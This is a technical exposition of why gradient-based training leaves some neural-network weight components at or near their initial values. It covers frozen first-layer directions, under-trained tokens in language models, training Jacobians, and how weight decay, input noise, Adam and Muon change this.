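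The choice of patches can therefore determine which weights stay at their initial values. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (Liang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a vector of nine coordinates contains three random numbers, each followed by two zeros. If a patch consists of three consecutive coordinates, every patch has the form $(t, 0, 0)$, and training can change only the filter's first weight. If a patch takes every third coordinate, one of the patches contains all three numbers, and training can change the filter in all three directions.

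When a convolutional layer is trained on real images, usually none of its weights stay exactly at their initial values. In a fully connected layer, a corner pixel that is black in every handwritten digit freezes one weight per unit. A 3×3 filter also passes over the middle of the digit, where all nine of its positions receive non-zero values. The filter's weights still change much faster in some directions than in others. A 3×3 filter on colour images has 27 weights, and Liang and colleagues found that 3 of the 27 directions contained 90% of the variance in ten million patches from CIFAR-10.

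### Why later layers are less constrained

The second layer follows the same formula, with the first layer's activations in place of the training inputs. In a single step, its rows move within the span of the current activations, which has at most $n$ dimensions for $n$ examples. The first layer also changes at each step, so the activations shift slightly. Over $T$ steps, the second layer's total movement lies in the span of all the activation vectors from those steps, which could have as many as $nT$ dimensions or fill the layer's whole input space. The weights are certain to keep their initial component along a direction only if that direction is orthogonal to all of these vectors.

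Nonlinear units widen the span even within one step. Ten inputs on a single line through the origin span only one dimension, but their activations can span ten. This is because each ReLU unit bends where its pre-activation crosses zero, and units with different biases bend at different points on the line. When there are many more examples than units, as with 50,000 images and a layer of 1,000 units, the activations may well span the whole space from the first step.

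Linear networks isolate the effect of activations that change during training. Take $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$, trained on $k$ inputs. Each step adds multiples of $v x_i^\top$ to $B$ and multiples of $Bx_i$ to $v$. By induction, $v$ never leaves the span of $v_0$ and $B_0x_1, \dots, B_0x_k$. If the hidden layer has more than $k+1$ units, the second-layer weights also keep their initial values along some directions.

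With a third layer, $f(x) = v \cdot CBx$, this argument fails. The updates to $B$ now contain $C^\top v$, and the updates to $v$ contain multiples of $CBx_i$. Each round of updates multiplies some vectors by $C_0^\top C_0$ once more, which generally produces new directions. Warmuth and colleagues ran into the same problem when they collected the end-to-end weight vectors that a linear network learns from $k$ examples for each of many possible targets. These vectors span at most $k+1$ dimensions for one layer and $2k+1$ for two, but the number is hard to bound for three.

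An exception occurs when $C_0$ is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, because $C_0^\top C_0$ is then a multiple of the identity, and multiplying by it creates no new directions. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) gives a general result of this kind for deep linear networks fitted to a $d \times d$ matrix of rank $r$. When all the initial weight matrices are scaled orthogonal matrices, each layer keeps a subspace of at least $d - 2r$ dimensions in which no learning takes place, although the weights there can still shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on the target. Ordinary random initial weights don't satisfy this orthogonality condition exactly.

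*Subspace Networks* (2025) measured the stable rank of the gradients of certain weight matrices in large language models. Stable rank is the squared size of the whole gradient divided by the squared size of its strongest direction. It stayed at about 5 or below throughout training, far below the possible maximum, and the paper concludes that the gradients are confined to a low-dimensional subspace. But a low stable rank means only that a few directions dominate each gradient. Many weaker ones can still be present, and the dominant ones can change from step to step, so the updates over a whole run may cover many more directions than those that dominate any single step.

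*No Subspace to Track* (2026) followed the 32 to 256 strongest gradient directions in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, and found that they do change during training. The subspace of these directions turned by 96.7 to 99.6% of the largest possible amount from one measurement to the next, which made it nearly orthogonal to the previous one. Much of the turning probably comes from the choice of examples. At a pretrained checkpoint of a smaller model, Pythia-160M, two different batches at the same step gave subspaces that differed by 73% of the maximum, compared with 74% between successive measurements. The cause hardly matters for freezing, because the weight changes add up over the run whether new directions come from new examples or from changing weights.

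So a low-dimensional gradient at each step is weak evidence that a component of the later layers' weights stays at its initial value. The accumulated movement can still be very uneven. In Belrose and Scherlis's small digit classifier, training hardly moved the parameters along most directions.

### Frozen weights with a changing output

Even where the first layer is exactly frozen, the network's output is not. Take the two-layer linear network $f(x) = v \cdot Bx$ again, and an input $u$ orthogonal to all the training inputs. The hidden layer's response $Bu$ keeps its initial value $B_0u$, but $v$ changes, because its own inputs $Bx_i$ are generally not zero. After $T$ steps, the output on $u$ has changed by

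$$f_T(u) - f_0(u) = (v_T - v_0) \cdot B_0 u = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_i e_{i,t}\, (B_t x_i) \cdot (B_0 u).$$

Although $x_i$ and $u$ are orthogonal, $B_t x_i$ and $B_0 u$ usually aren't. Both inputs activate the same hidden units, and training has changed how much each unit contributes to the output.

The size of the change depends on two effects. If the hidden layer is very wide and starts with independent random weights, $B_0$ nearly preserves right angles, so $(B_0x_i) \cdot (B_0u)$ is small compared with the product of the two vectors' lengths, and the output on $u$ changes little at first. Training also adds multiples of $v$ to $B_t x_i$. Their dot product with $B_0u$ is a multiple of $v \cdot B_0u$, which is the output on $u$, so training can amplify or shrink the output the network already gave on $u$.

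In a network with nonlinear units, if $u$ is orthogonal to the training data, the input $x + u$ gives the first layer the trained response $Wx$ plus a fixed random offset $W_0u$, and the later layers process the sum with trained weights. This offset is why a small $u$ can flip the network's decision in the theorems of Melamed and colleagues.

Keeping the output on some input fixed requires protecting every layer. Saha and colleagues do this to stop a network from forgetting old tasks. After each task, they store the main directions of every layer's inputs and remove them from all later gradients. If they removed every direction of the old inputs, an old input would produce the same activations in the first layer, hence the same input to the second, and so on up to the output. Because the method stores only the main directions, it preserves the old outputs only approximately.

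*GradOrth* (Behpour, Doan and colleagues, 2023) uses the same stored directions to recognise off-distribution inputs. It computes the gradient that a new input would produce in a trained network's last layer, and flags the input if only a small part of that gradient lies along the main directions of the layer's inputs on familiar data.

### Deep linear students

Phuong and Lampert worked out how far the orthogonal part can grow when a deep linear student is trained to match a linear teacher's probabilities. The student computes $w \cdot x$, where $w^\top = W_N \cdots W_1$ is a product of $N$ matrices. On an input $u$ orthogonal to the data, the output is $W_N \cdots W_2\,(W_1u)$. During training, $W_1u$ stays at its initial value while the product of the upper layers grows.

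Their Theorem 2 assumes infinitesimally small steps and a balanced start, in which $W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1} = W_j W_j^\top$ for each pair of neighbouring layers. Balanced layers all have the same size $s$ and keep this balance during training. The end-to-end vector $w$ then has length $s^N$ and the product of the upper $N-1$ layers has size $s^{N-1}$, which gives the growth law

$$\frac{\|(I-P)w(t)\|}{\|(I-P)w(0)\|} = \left(\frac{\|w(t)\|}{\|w(0)\|}\right)^{(N-1)/N}.$$

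For $N = 1$ the exponent is zero, so the orthogonal component stays constant, as in the linear case. For two layers, this component grows tenfold when the length of $w$ grows a hundredfold. Its direction does not change, and its share of $w$ shrinks as $w$ gets longer.

With at least as many examples as input dimensions, the deep student recovers the teacher exactly, like the linear one. With fewer, how close it ends to $Pw_*$ depends on how close to zero it starts. Write $\rho$ for the initial length $\|w(0)\|$ divided by $\|Pw_*\|$, and suppose $\rho < 1$. The proof bounds the final distance by

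$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \frac{\|w(t) - Pw_*\|^2}{\|Pw_*\|^2} \le \frac{\rho^{2/N}}{1 - \rho^{2/N}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.01$, the guaranteed relative distance is about 10% with two layers, 33% with four and 81% with ten. Keeping it at 10% requires $\rho$ to be about $10^{-N}$. This is less demanding than it looks, because $w(0)$ is a product of $N$ matrices, so making each one ten times smaller makes the product $10^N$ times smaller.

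The theorem also requires the initial loss to be lower than the loss at $w = 0$, so that training can't get stuck at the point where all the gradients vanish. According to Phuong and Lampert, flipping the sign of one layer is enough to meet this condition.

Balance is the more restrictive condition. When the network has a single output, $W_N$ is a single row, and exact balance forces every other weight matrix to have rank one. Ordinary random matrices have higher rank. Phuong and Lampert argue that weights near zero are approximately balanced and cite some evidence that this suffices, but the exact growth law applies only to the balanced case.

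### Tokens that never occur in training

First-layer freezing occurs in practice in language models. A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its first layer stores a vector for each token, called its input embedding. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by an input with a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else. If a token never occurs in the training text, its input is always 0, like that of a pixel that is always black, so its embedding receives no gradient.

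Vocabularies contain such tokens because developers often build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed automated methods for detecting these tokens and found severely under-trained ones in every model they tested, across a wide range of models. These tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. They confirmed the best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on other data. They did not confirm it in GPT-2 itself.

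Without weight decay, the input embedding of an unseen token stays at its initial value, and with weight decay it shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo found evidence of both. The embeddings of untrained tokens were close to zero in OLMo v1.7, which applies weight decay to the embeddings, but not in the first version of OLMo, which had no weight decay. Pythia applies weight decay only to weights that the current batch uses, and its embeddings of under-trained tokens were small but not zero.

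Training changes the model's behaviour on the token even though the embedding stays frozen, because all the later layers change. Those layers then process a vector unlike any they were trained on, and the model can invent content, produce garbled text or fail to repeat the token.

On the output side, the situation is different. To predict the next token, the model computes a score $o_k \cdot h$ for each token $k$, where $h$ is the final activation vector and $o_k$ is the token's output embedding. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $o_k$ is

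$$(p_k - y_k)\, h,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct next token and 0 for all others. For a token that never occurs, $y_k$ is always 0 but $p_k$ is always positive, so training pushes $o_k$ away from $h$ at every position in the text. All absent tokens receive similar pushes, and their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

Land and Bartolo turned this into a detection method. They average the output embeddings of some tokens known to be unused and look for other tokens whose output embeddings point in a similar direction. In OLMo v1.7, whose training data are public, both this measure and the size of the input embeddings closely tracked how often each token occurred in training.

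Some models use tied embeddings, where one matrix serves as both input and output embedding. The gradient through the softmax then changes an unseen token's input embedding too, so it no longer stays at its initial value. *MUTANT* (2025) applied the detection method to tied models with a billion parameters, using added dummy tokens that never occurred in training as the reference. A vocabulary whose last tenth of entries could span several words left far fewer under-trained tokens than a conventional vocabulary of similar size.

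Recent work usually studies the broader class of glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically, whatever the cause. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes them to tokens appearing too rarely in the training text. In *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues tested whether models could repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. Llama-3.1-8B failed at least one test on 17.17% of its tokens, and the much newer Qwen3.8-27B did so on 11.86%.

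Frozen embeddings can account for only a small part of these failures. Land and Bartolo tested only the most likely candidates in Llama 3 8B, whose vocabulary is the same size as Llama 3.1's, and confirmed that 556 of its 128,256 tokens (0.4%) were under-trained. A model may also miscount the letters of a token it has seen many times.

Tang and colleagues fixed 85% of glitch tokens, on average across ten models, without changing any weights. They replaced each glitch token in the input with a sequence of other tokens that spells the same text. For a token that never occurred in training, this gives the later layers trained embeddings instead of an untrained one.

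## How closely practical training keeps to the restriction

The exact results so far concern plain gradient descent and directions orthogonal to every training input. Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, training stops after a limited number of steps, and practitioners rarely use plain gradient descent. Stopping early preserves more of the initial weights than the theorems guarantee. Weight decay, noise and adaptive optimisers preserve less, because they change weights that plain gradient descent would not change.

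### Slow directions

As with the linear student, each step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance from the minimum by a fixed factor along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the curvature along that direction is $\lambda$, the fraction of the initial distance that remains after $T$ steps is

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T.$$

For the linear student with summed squared error, $\lambda$ is twice the corresponding eigenvalue of the matrix $A$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $T = 100$, about 0.003% of the initial distance remains if $\lambda = 1$, and 99% remains if $\lambda = 0.001$. Halving the distance in the second case would take about 6,900 steps. As a rule of thumb, directions with curvature well below $1/(\eta T)$, which is 0.1 in this example, still have most of their initial component when training stops.

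This barely shows in the training loss. A distance of 1 along the direction with $\lambda = 0.001$ adds only 0.0005 to the loss, but on a new input with a component of 1 along that direction, the student's output is off by 1. A larger step size shrinks this distance faster, but steps above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ make the distance grow along the steepest direction. If the largest curvature is 1, even a step size of 2 leaves 82% of the slow component after 100 steps.

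With the logistic loss, the curvature also falls during training, because examples that the classifier confidently gets right contribute almost nothing to it. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) shows that the weights can then keep part of their initial component along a direction inside the data span, however long training runs.

Their data come in mirror-image pairs. After multiplying each input by its label, a pair has the form $a e_1 \pm u$, where $e_1$ is the direction that separates the classes and $u$ is a sideways offset. In one of their experiments, the examples nearest the boundary have $a = 1$ and vary sideways only along $e_2$. Only examples with $a = 4$ vary along $e_3$. The weight along $e_1$ grows like $\log t$, so the curvature falls roughly as $1/t$ along $e_2$ and as $1/t^4$ along $e_3$. The sum of $1/t$ over all steps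 is infinite, so the $e_2$ component shrinks to zero, but the sum of $1/t^4$ is finite, so the $e_3$ component levels off. For small steps, integrating the equations approximately gives a final $e_3$ component a little under two thirds of its initial size.

Tarmoun and colleagues started this component at 0.15, trained for 20,000 steps and tested on points near $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(1, 0, -2)$, where a leftover weight along $e_3$ pushes the output in opposite directions. The leftover was consistently larger than in a control run whose data included examples near the boundary that varied along $e_3$. The gap widened at large step sizes, because large steps make the component oscillate and grow before training settles. (In other configurations, larger steps reduced the leftover.)

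They compare $e_3$ to a misleading cue, such as background texture, that correlates with the label in training but not at test time. The comparison is loose because the third coordinate has no correlation with the label in mirror-image pairs, so what remains there comes from the initial weights, not from learning. The data are three-dimensional and artificial, and the experiment shows only that the effect is possible.

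### The training Jacobian

Belrose and Scherlis, whose small digit classifier hardly changed along most directions, treat training as a function that takes an initial parameter vector $\theta_0$ to a final one, $F(\theta_0)$. For a small shift $\delta$ in the starting point,

$$F(\theta_0 + \delta) \approx F(\theta_0) + J\delta,$$

where $J$, the training Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones. Its singular value decomposition gives a set of orthogonal directions in the initial parameters and the factor by which training stretches or shrinks a shift along each. On a quadratic loss this factor is $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, up to sign. It equals 1 along a frozen direction and 0.99 along the slow direction above, so a singular value close to one can't by itself distinguish the two.

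The network had 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, with 4,810 parameters. Belrose and Scherlis trained it for 25 epochs, using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, until the training loss was near zero. The bulk is the set of roughly 3,000 directions with singular values extremely close to one. Training magnified shifts along about 500 other directions and shrank them along about 750. For a representative bulk direction, the linear approximation held for shifts of every size tested, up to 1,000. Along the most magnified direction, it broke down for shifts between 0.1 and 1.

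Three of the 64 pixels are blank in every image of this dataset, which freezes 192 first-layer weights exactly, but these account for only a small part of the bulk. In the untrained network, only about 600 directions had practically no effect on the predictions for test digits. These overlapped strongly with the bulk, but the bulk is five times as large, so many of its directions are probably slow rather than strictly frozen.

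Shifts along the bulk barely change predictions for test digits but do change those for white noise. They also change predictions for test digits with inverted colours, which are still recognisable, and their effect there is closer to that of other shifts. Ordinary test data can therefore fail to reveal thousands of directions that influence a network's output on a simple transformation of the same images.

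The bulk depends mostly on the training inputs and nearly disappears when they are white noise. Two networks with different random initial weights had much more similar bulks than expected by chance. So did two networks with the same initial weights when one was trained on shuffled labels. When Belrose and Scherlis restricted training to the bulk, it made no progress unless they enlarged the bulk to about 4,000 dimensions. Training restricted to the directions outside the bulk worked essentially as well as normal training.

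The main limitation is scale, because the number of entries in the Jacobian is the square of the number of parameters. For LeNet-5, an early convolutional network with 61,706 parameters, that is 3.8 billion entries, and computing the singular values took hundreds of CPU-days. Most of the singular values were again very close to one, this time after training on MNIST with Adam, an adaptive optimiser. But Belrose and Scherlis could not compute the directions in time, so they could not test the directions' effect on noise. Singular values alone don't show that a shift keeps its direction, since a rotation also has all its singular values equal to one. Nobody can compute the full matrix for a model with billions of parameters.

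A direction that has no effect on the training data may have none on unfamiliar data either. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) looked for large regions of parameter space in which a trained network's outputs on a dataset stay constant. Their main network had three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and learned MNIST with Adam. Once it fitted the data well, the outputs stayed constant along 16 to 64% of the dimensions of the second and third layers' weights, depending on the layer and the run. At most 7% came from weight changes orthogonal to all of a layer's inputs. In the second layer, most of the rest came from units that are inactive on many images, because changing such a unit's incoming weights can affect the outputs only for images that activate it.

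Lanzillotta and Hofmann then replaced the test digits with pure noise. On average, 99.9% of the second layer's space and 98.9% of the third layer's still had no effect on the output, to a first approximation. When they added photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), the share with no effect was 96.7 to 99.4%.

The two experiments concern different layers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Belrose and Scherlis. In the 4,810-parameter network, 4,096 parameters are first-layer weights, which act directly on the pixels, and noise activates pixel combinations that digits never do. Lanzillotta and Hofmann's noise result concerns later layers. Their network also receives only the 256 principal components of each image, so any noise outside those components never reaches it. Untouched directions in the first layer are therefore a plausible source of odd behaviour on unfamiliar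 inputs, while many of those in later layers may be harmless.

### Does training happen in a tiny subspace?

In 2018 Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer reported that, after a short initial period, the gradient of a classifier lies almost entirely in the span of a few eigenvectors of the Hessian, about as many as there are classes. A ten-class problem would have about ten such directions out of perhaps millions. If all learning took place in those directions, the parameter vector's components in all the others would keep their initial values.

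In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) reproduced the observation and tested this interpretation. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences. Once the gradient had aligned with the top eigenvectors, they projected each update onto those eigenvectors, recomputed at every step, and the training loss stopped falling. When they instead removed the component along those eigenvectors, which made up most of each update, the loss fell as fast as before.

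The explanation involves slow directions. Song and colleagues illustrate it with the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2 + y^2)$, a valley that is steep along $x$ and nearly flat along $y$. At the point $(0.01,\ 0.5)$ the gradient is $(10,\ 0.5)$, which points almost exactly along $x$, although nearly all the remaining distance to the minimum is along $y$. In stochastic gradient descent, the random choice of examples keeps knocking the parameters slightly up the steep sides, and the gradient mostly undoes these knocks. Switching to the full dataset at every step made the alignment vanish almost at once, while the path of the parameters hardly changed. (With very large steps, the alignment appears even without random sampling, because the parameters bounce between the valley's sides.)

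Song and colleagues use "bulk" for every direction outside the top few eigenvectors, and they find that learning happens there. Belrose and Scherlis use it for the directions that training leaves unchanged. The two results are compatible because, in the small digit network, about 1,800 of the 4,810 directions lay outside the unchanged set, far more than the top ten.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) give a more precise result for a restricted case. They consider a two-layer network with $d$ inputs and $K$ outputs, where $K$ is less than half of $d$, and train only the first layer by gradient descent on squared error. The activation function is smooth, and the initial weight matrix is a small multiple $\epsilon$ of a matrix with orthonormal columns. They identify a fixed subspace of $d - 2K$ input directions, determined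 by the initial weights and the first gradient, in which the weights change only slightly at each step. For a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, this subspace has 764 dimensions.

The reason is that when the initial weights are tiny, every hidden unit operates near zero, where a smooth activation function is almost a straight line. The first gradient is then approximately

$$-\phi'(0)\, W_2^\top Y X^\top,$$

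where $\phi'(0)$ is the slope of the activation function at zero, $W_2$ is the second layer, and the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and targets. This matrix has rank at most $K$, because $Y$ has only $K$ rows. ReLU has a kink at zero, and in the experiments the restriction was much weaker for ReLU networks.

This restriction has a different cause from first-layer freezing. Xu and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction, so the data span is the whole space and the projection argument implies no freezing. Here the small number of outputs limits the movement, and the labels help determine which directions stay nearly still. The theorem bounds the movement but does not rule it out. It assumes that the gradient shrinks at a certain rate during training, which Xu and colleagues checked in experiments but did not prove.

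Even outside the theorem's conditions, with deeper networks, unwhitened data and cross-entropy loss, most of the weight change fell in the predicted subspace. A smaller share did with the optimisers Adam and Muon. On Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, a four-layer network restricted to 20 suitably chosen dimensions per layer performed almost as well as the full network, while one restricted to 20 random dimensions did much worse.

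### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is now the decay rate and not a curvature. A component that receives no gradient has nothing to counteract this. After $T$ steps it has shrunk to

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$$

of its initial size. The expression is the same as for slow directions, but the component now moves towards zero and not towards the teacher's value. Weight decay therefore removes only the random part of a linear student's error outside the data span.

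Most language models train with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical decay rate. With a constant step size of 0.0003, the product $\eta\lambda$ is 0.00003, and about 5% of an untouched component survives 100,000 steps. If the step size instead falls linearly to zero, as *Straight to Zero* recommends, its average is half as large and 22% survives. After 10,000 steps at the constant step size, 74% remains. Whether weight decay removes the initial weights thus depends on the sum of the step sizes, and a short training run with ordinary settings may remove little.

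*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) describes the trained weights as a moving average of past updates, in which older updates count exponentially less. The initial weights fade like the oldest update. Newer updates replace them along directions that receive regular gradients, but nothing replaces them along directions that receive no gradient.

Weight decay also changes what a student learns along slow directions. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss with curvature $\mu$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the weight settles at $\mu/(\mu+\lambda)$ times the teacher's value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 91% of the teacher's value if $\mu = 1$, but only 1% if $\mu = 0.001$. Training longer doesn't close this gap, because the loss gradient and the weight decay cancel at that point.

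Traces of a language model's initial weights can remain after substantial training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compares the output biases of untrained transformers with those of the same models after training on about 10 billion tokens. In every pair tested, the trained model's biases still correlated with its biases at initialization ($p < 0.01$), closely enough to identify the random seed.

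*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with different initial weights behaved more alike as they trained longer on the same data, up to a trillion tokens. That is a hundred times as much training as in the other experiment, and a statistical fingerprint is also easier to preserve than a visible difference in behaviour. Neither experiment isolates the component of the parameters outside the gradient span, so neither shows that this component preserves the trace of the initial weights.

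### Noise on the inputs

Adding random noise to the training inputs gives them a component in every direction. Suppose a linear student sees $x + \xi$ in place of $x$, where $\xi$ is fresh noise at every step, with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate. If the target stays at $y$, the correct output for the clean input, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w \cdot (x+\xi) - y)^2\big] = (w \cdot x - y)^2 + \tau^2 \|w\|^2.$$

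The cross term vanishes because the noise has mean zero. The noise therefore acts like a penalty on the squared length of the weights, and on average each step multiplies the component outside the data span by $1 - 2\eta\tau^2$. When noise with $\tau = 0.1$ is added to the two-weight student that trains on $(1, 0)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the second weight, which stayed at 0.8 without noise, halves about every 350 steps, apart from random jitter. The first weight settles near 2.97, slightly below the teacher's 3.

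In distillation there is a second option, because the teacher can label the noisy input itself. The target is then $w_* \cdot (x + \xi)$, and the expected squared error becomes

$$\big((w - w_*) \cdot x\big)^2 + \tau^2 \|w - w_*\|^2.$$

When the labels come from the noisy inputs, the noise pulls the student towards the teacher in every direction. The student's second weight moves from 0.8 to the teacher's $-1$, at the same rate at which it decays to zero when the labels come from the clean inputs.

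For a deep student that already fits the data, with small noise and clean targets, the extra term is approximately $\tau^2$ times the squared slope of the output with respect to the input. This term penalises steep responses near the training points, including responses to changes orthogonal to the data, but it doesn't necessarily shrink any particular weight.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. Each step is still a combination of gradients, so the total movement stays in the gradient span. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) points out that, for least squares, a method that starts in the data span and uses only linear combinations of gradients and earlier iterates can't leave that span. Such methods include stochastic gradient descent, both common forms of momentum and the conjugate gradient method.

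Adam breaks the argument by rescaling each parameter's update separately. For every parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by

$$-\eta\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. At the first step, $\hat m$ equals the gradient and $\hat v$ equals its square, so every parameter with a nonzero gradient moves by almost exactly $\eta$, whatever the gradient's size.

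Suppose a linear student trains on the input $(3, 1)$ and its first gradient is $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along $(3, 1)$, which doesn't change the output on the orthogonal input $(1, -3)$. Adam's first step is $-\eta(1, 1)$, which changes that output by $-\eta(1 - 3) = 2\eta$.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, worked out where such steps lead for a linear model with a single training input $x$. As a simplified stand-in for Adam they use sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and keeps only the gradient's sign. With a single output and a suitably decreasing step size, it converges from zero to

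$$w = \frac{y\, \mathrm{sign}(x)}{\|x\|_1},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest largest weight. If $x = (3, 1)$ and the target is 4, sign descent ends at $(1, 1)$ and gradient descent at $(1.2,\ 0.4)$. On $(1, -3)$, the first student outputs $-2$ and the second 0.

A student can leave the span of its gradients without learning anything about the teacher outside that span. Teachers with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$ both output 4 on the training input, so sign descent produces the same student for both. On $(1, -3)$, the first teacher outputs $-2$ and the second outputs 8. The student also outputs $-2$, which matches the first teacher exactly but differs from the second by 10. If its output had stayed at zero, it would have differed from the second by only 8.

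Adam can even increase the error outside the training data. Suppose the two-weight student again starts with weights $(0.5,\ 0.8)$ and the teacher has weights $(3, -1)$, but the training input is $(1,\ 0.001)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Gradient descent fits this input mostly by changing the first weight, and the second moves only from 0.8 to 0.8025. Adam moves both weights by nearly equal amounts and ends near $(3.0,\ 3.3)$. Both students fit the training example, but on $(0, 1)$, where the teacher outputs $-1$, Adam raises the error from 1.8 to 4.3.

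But if the second coordinate is exactly zero, $m$ and $v$ are both zero and Adam does not change the weight. So under Adam without weight decay, the weights from a pixel that is always black keep their initial values, as do the input embeddings of tokens that never occur (unless the model ties its input and output embeddings). Adam also preserves the difference between two weights whose gradients are always equal. In the shape-and-colour example, it would move both weights by the same amount, and the student would give the same answer on a round blue object as it did before training.

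The first-layer result $Wu = W_0u$ holds for every $u$ orthogonal to the data under gradient descent, but under Adam it is guaranteed only in special cases such as these. Rotating the inputs can therefore change whether a direction stays frozen under Adam, though it does not affect the linear result under gradient descent.

Rescaling each coordinate separately causes the departure, but an optimiser can adapt its steps without doing this. AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, usually divides each coordinate of the gradient by a measure of its past values. Another version uses a full matrix built from past gradients. *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) shows that the full-matrix version, when it starts from zero, stays in the data span and reaches the smallest-norm solution, while the per-coordinate version need not reach that solution. The number of entries in the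 full matrix is the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for large networks.

Adam also speeds up slow directions. Song and colleagues measured each optimiser's effective step size, meaning how far it moved relative to the gradient, when training their small transformer. Gradient descent used a step size of 0.01 in every direction. Adding momentum raised the average outside the two steepest directions to 0.083. Adam without momentum averaged 0.47 there, against 0.03 along the steepest two. Adam may therefore substantially change the weights along directions where gradient descent would have preserved most of their initial component.

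With hard labels, the initial weights can have a more lasting effect under adaptive methods than under gradient descent. When gradient descent is run on separable data, the direction of the weights eventually stops depending on the starting point. Soudry and colleagues note that for methods such as AdaGrad, the limiting direction can depend on both the starting point and the step size. In their example, momentum made no qualitative difference, but Adam had not reached the maximum-margin classifier after two million epochs.

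When Adam treats weight decay as a penalty in the loss, instead of applying it separately as AdamW does, it rescales the penalty's gradient too. For a weight that gets no gradient from the data, the penalty's gradient is the only one, so the weight moves towards zero by about the step size $\eta$ at each step, almost regardless of how weak the penalty is. With $\eta = 0.001$, a weight that starts at 0.02 would be close to zero after a few dozen steps.

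### Muon

Muon, which according to Qu and colleagues has trained language models with up to a trillion parameters, rescales whole weight matrices. Write the gradient of a layer's weight matrix as

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^r \sigma_k\, a_k b_k^\top,$$

its singular value decomposition, with positive singular values $\sigma_k$ and orthonormal sets of vectors $a_k$ and $b_k$. In its ideal form, Muon replaces every $\sigma_k$ by 1 and moves the weights along

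$$O = \sum_{k=1}^r a_k b_k^\top.$$

*When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (Davis and Drusvyatskiy, 2025) describes a spectral gradient update as a step that keeps the gradient's singular vectors but has a flat spectrum.

The vectors $b_k$ span the row space of $G$, which lies in the span of the layer's inputs. If $u$ is orthogonal to all those inputs, then $Gu = 0$ and every $b_k \cdot u$ is zero, so $Ou = 0$. In the first layer, $Wu$ therefore keeps its initial value $W_0u$, as it does under gradient descent. For the single training input $(3, 1)$ with target 4, Qu and colleagues' theorem for Muon gives $(1.2,\ 0.4)$, the same end point as gradient descent.

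Practical Muon computes $O$ only approximately, but the argument still holds. Muon first adds momentum, which combines gradients whose rows all lie in the same span. It then applies a few rounds of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which replaces a matrix $X$ with a combination of $X$, $XX^\top X$ and similar products. Each product ends in $X$, so if $Xu = 0$ before a round, $Xu$ is still zero afterwards.

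Within the span, Muon moves the weights very differently. Suppose a layer with two units and three inputs has the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.05 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times further along the first input direction than along the second. Ideal Muon moves them equally far along both, and neither method changes the weights from the third input. Under Muon, a very small gradient therefore has a very different effect from no gradient, while under gradient descent the effects are nearly the same over a short run.

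This matters in hidden layers, where slow directions are common. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found that a few directions dominate the activations in a small GPT-style language model throughout training, and they proved similar results for several kinds of network with random weights. Muon spreads its updates over more directions. In two language models with 561 million parameters, Qu and colleagues found that the attention weights had a notably higher stable rank after training with Muon than with Adam.

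Practical Muon doesn't always equalise the directions in the long run. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) writes Muon's practical update as a gradient descent step plus a perturbation whose sum over all steps is finite, so Muon's path stays within a bounded distance of gradient descent's. Under the conditions of that analysis, practical Muon can lose the preference for particular solutions that distinguishes ideal Muon from gradient descent.

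In a language model, Muon usually trains only the weight matrices inside the network. Adam trains the biases and the embedding table, which is the layer whose inputs never change. Adam does not change the table's rows for absent tokens, apart from any weight decay. Muon's restriction applies in the later layers, where changing activations may leave few directions untouched anyway.

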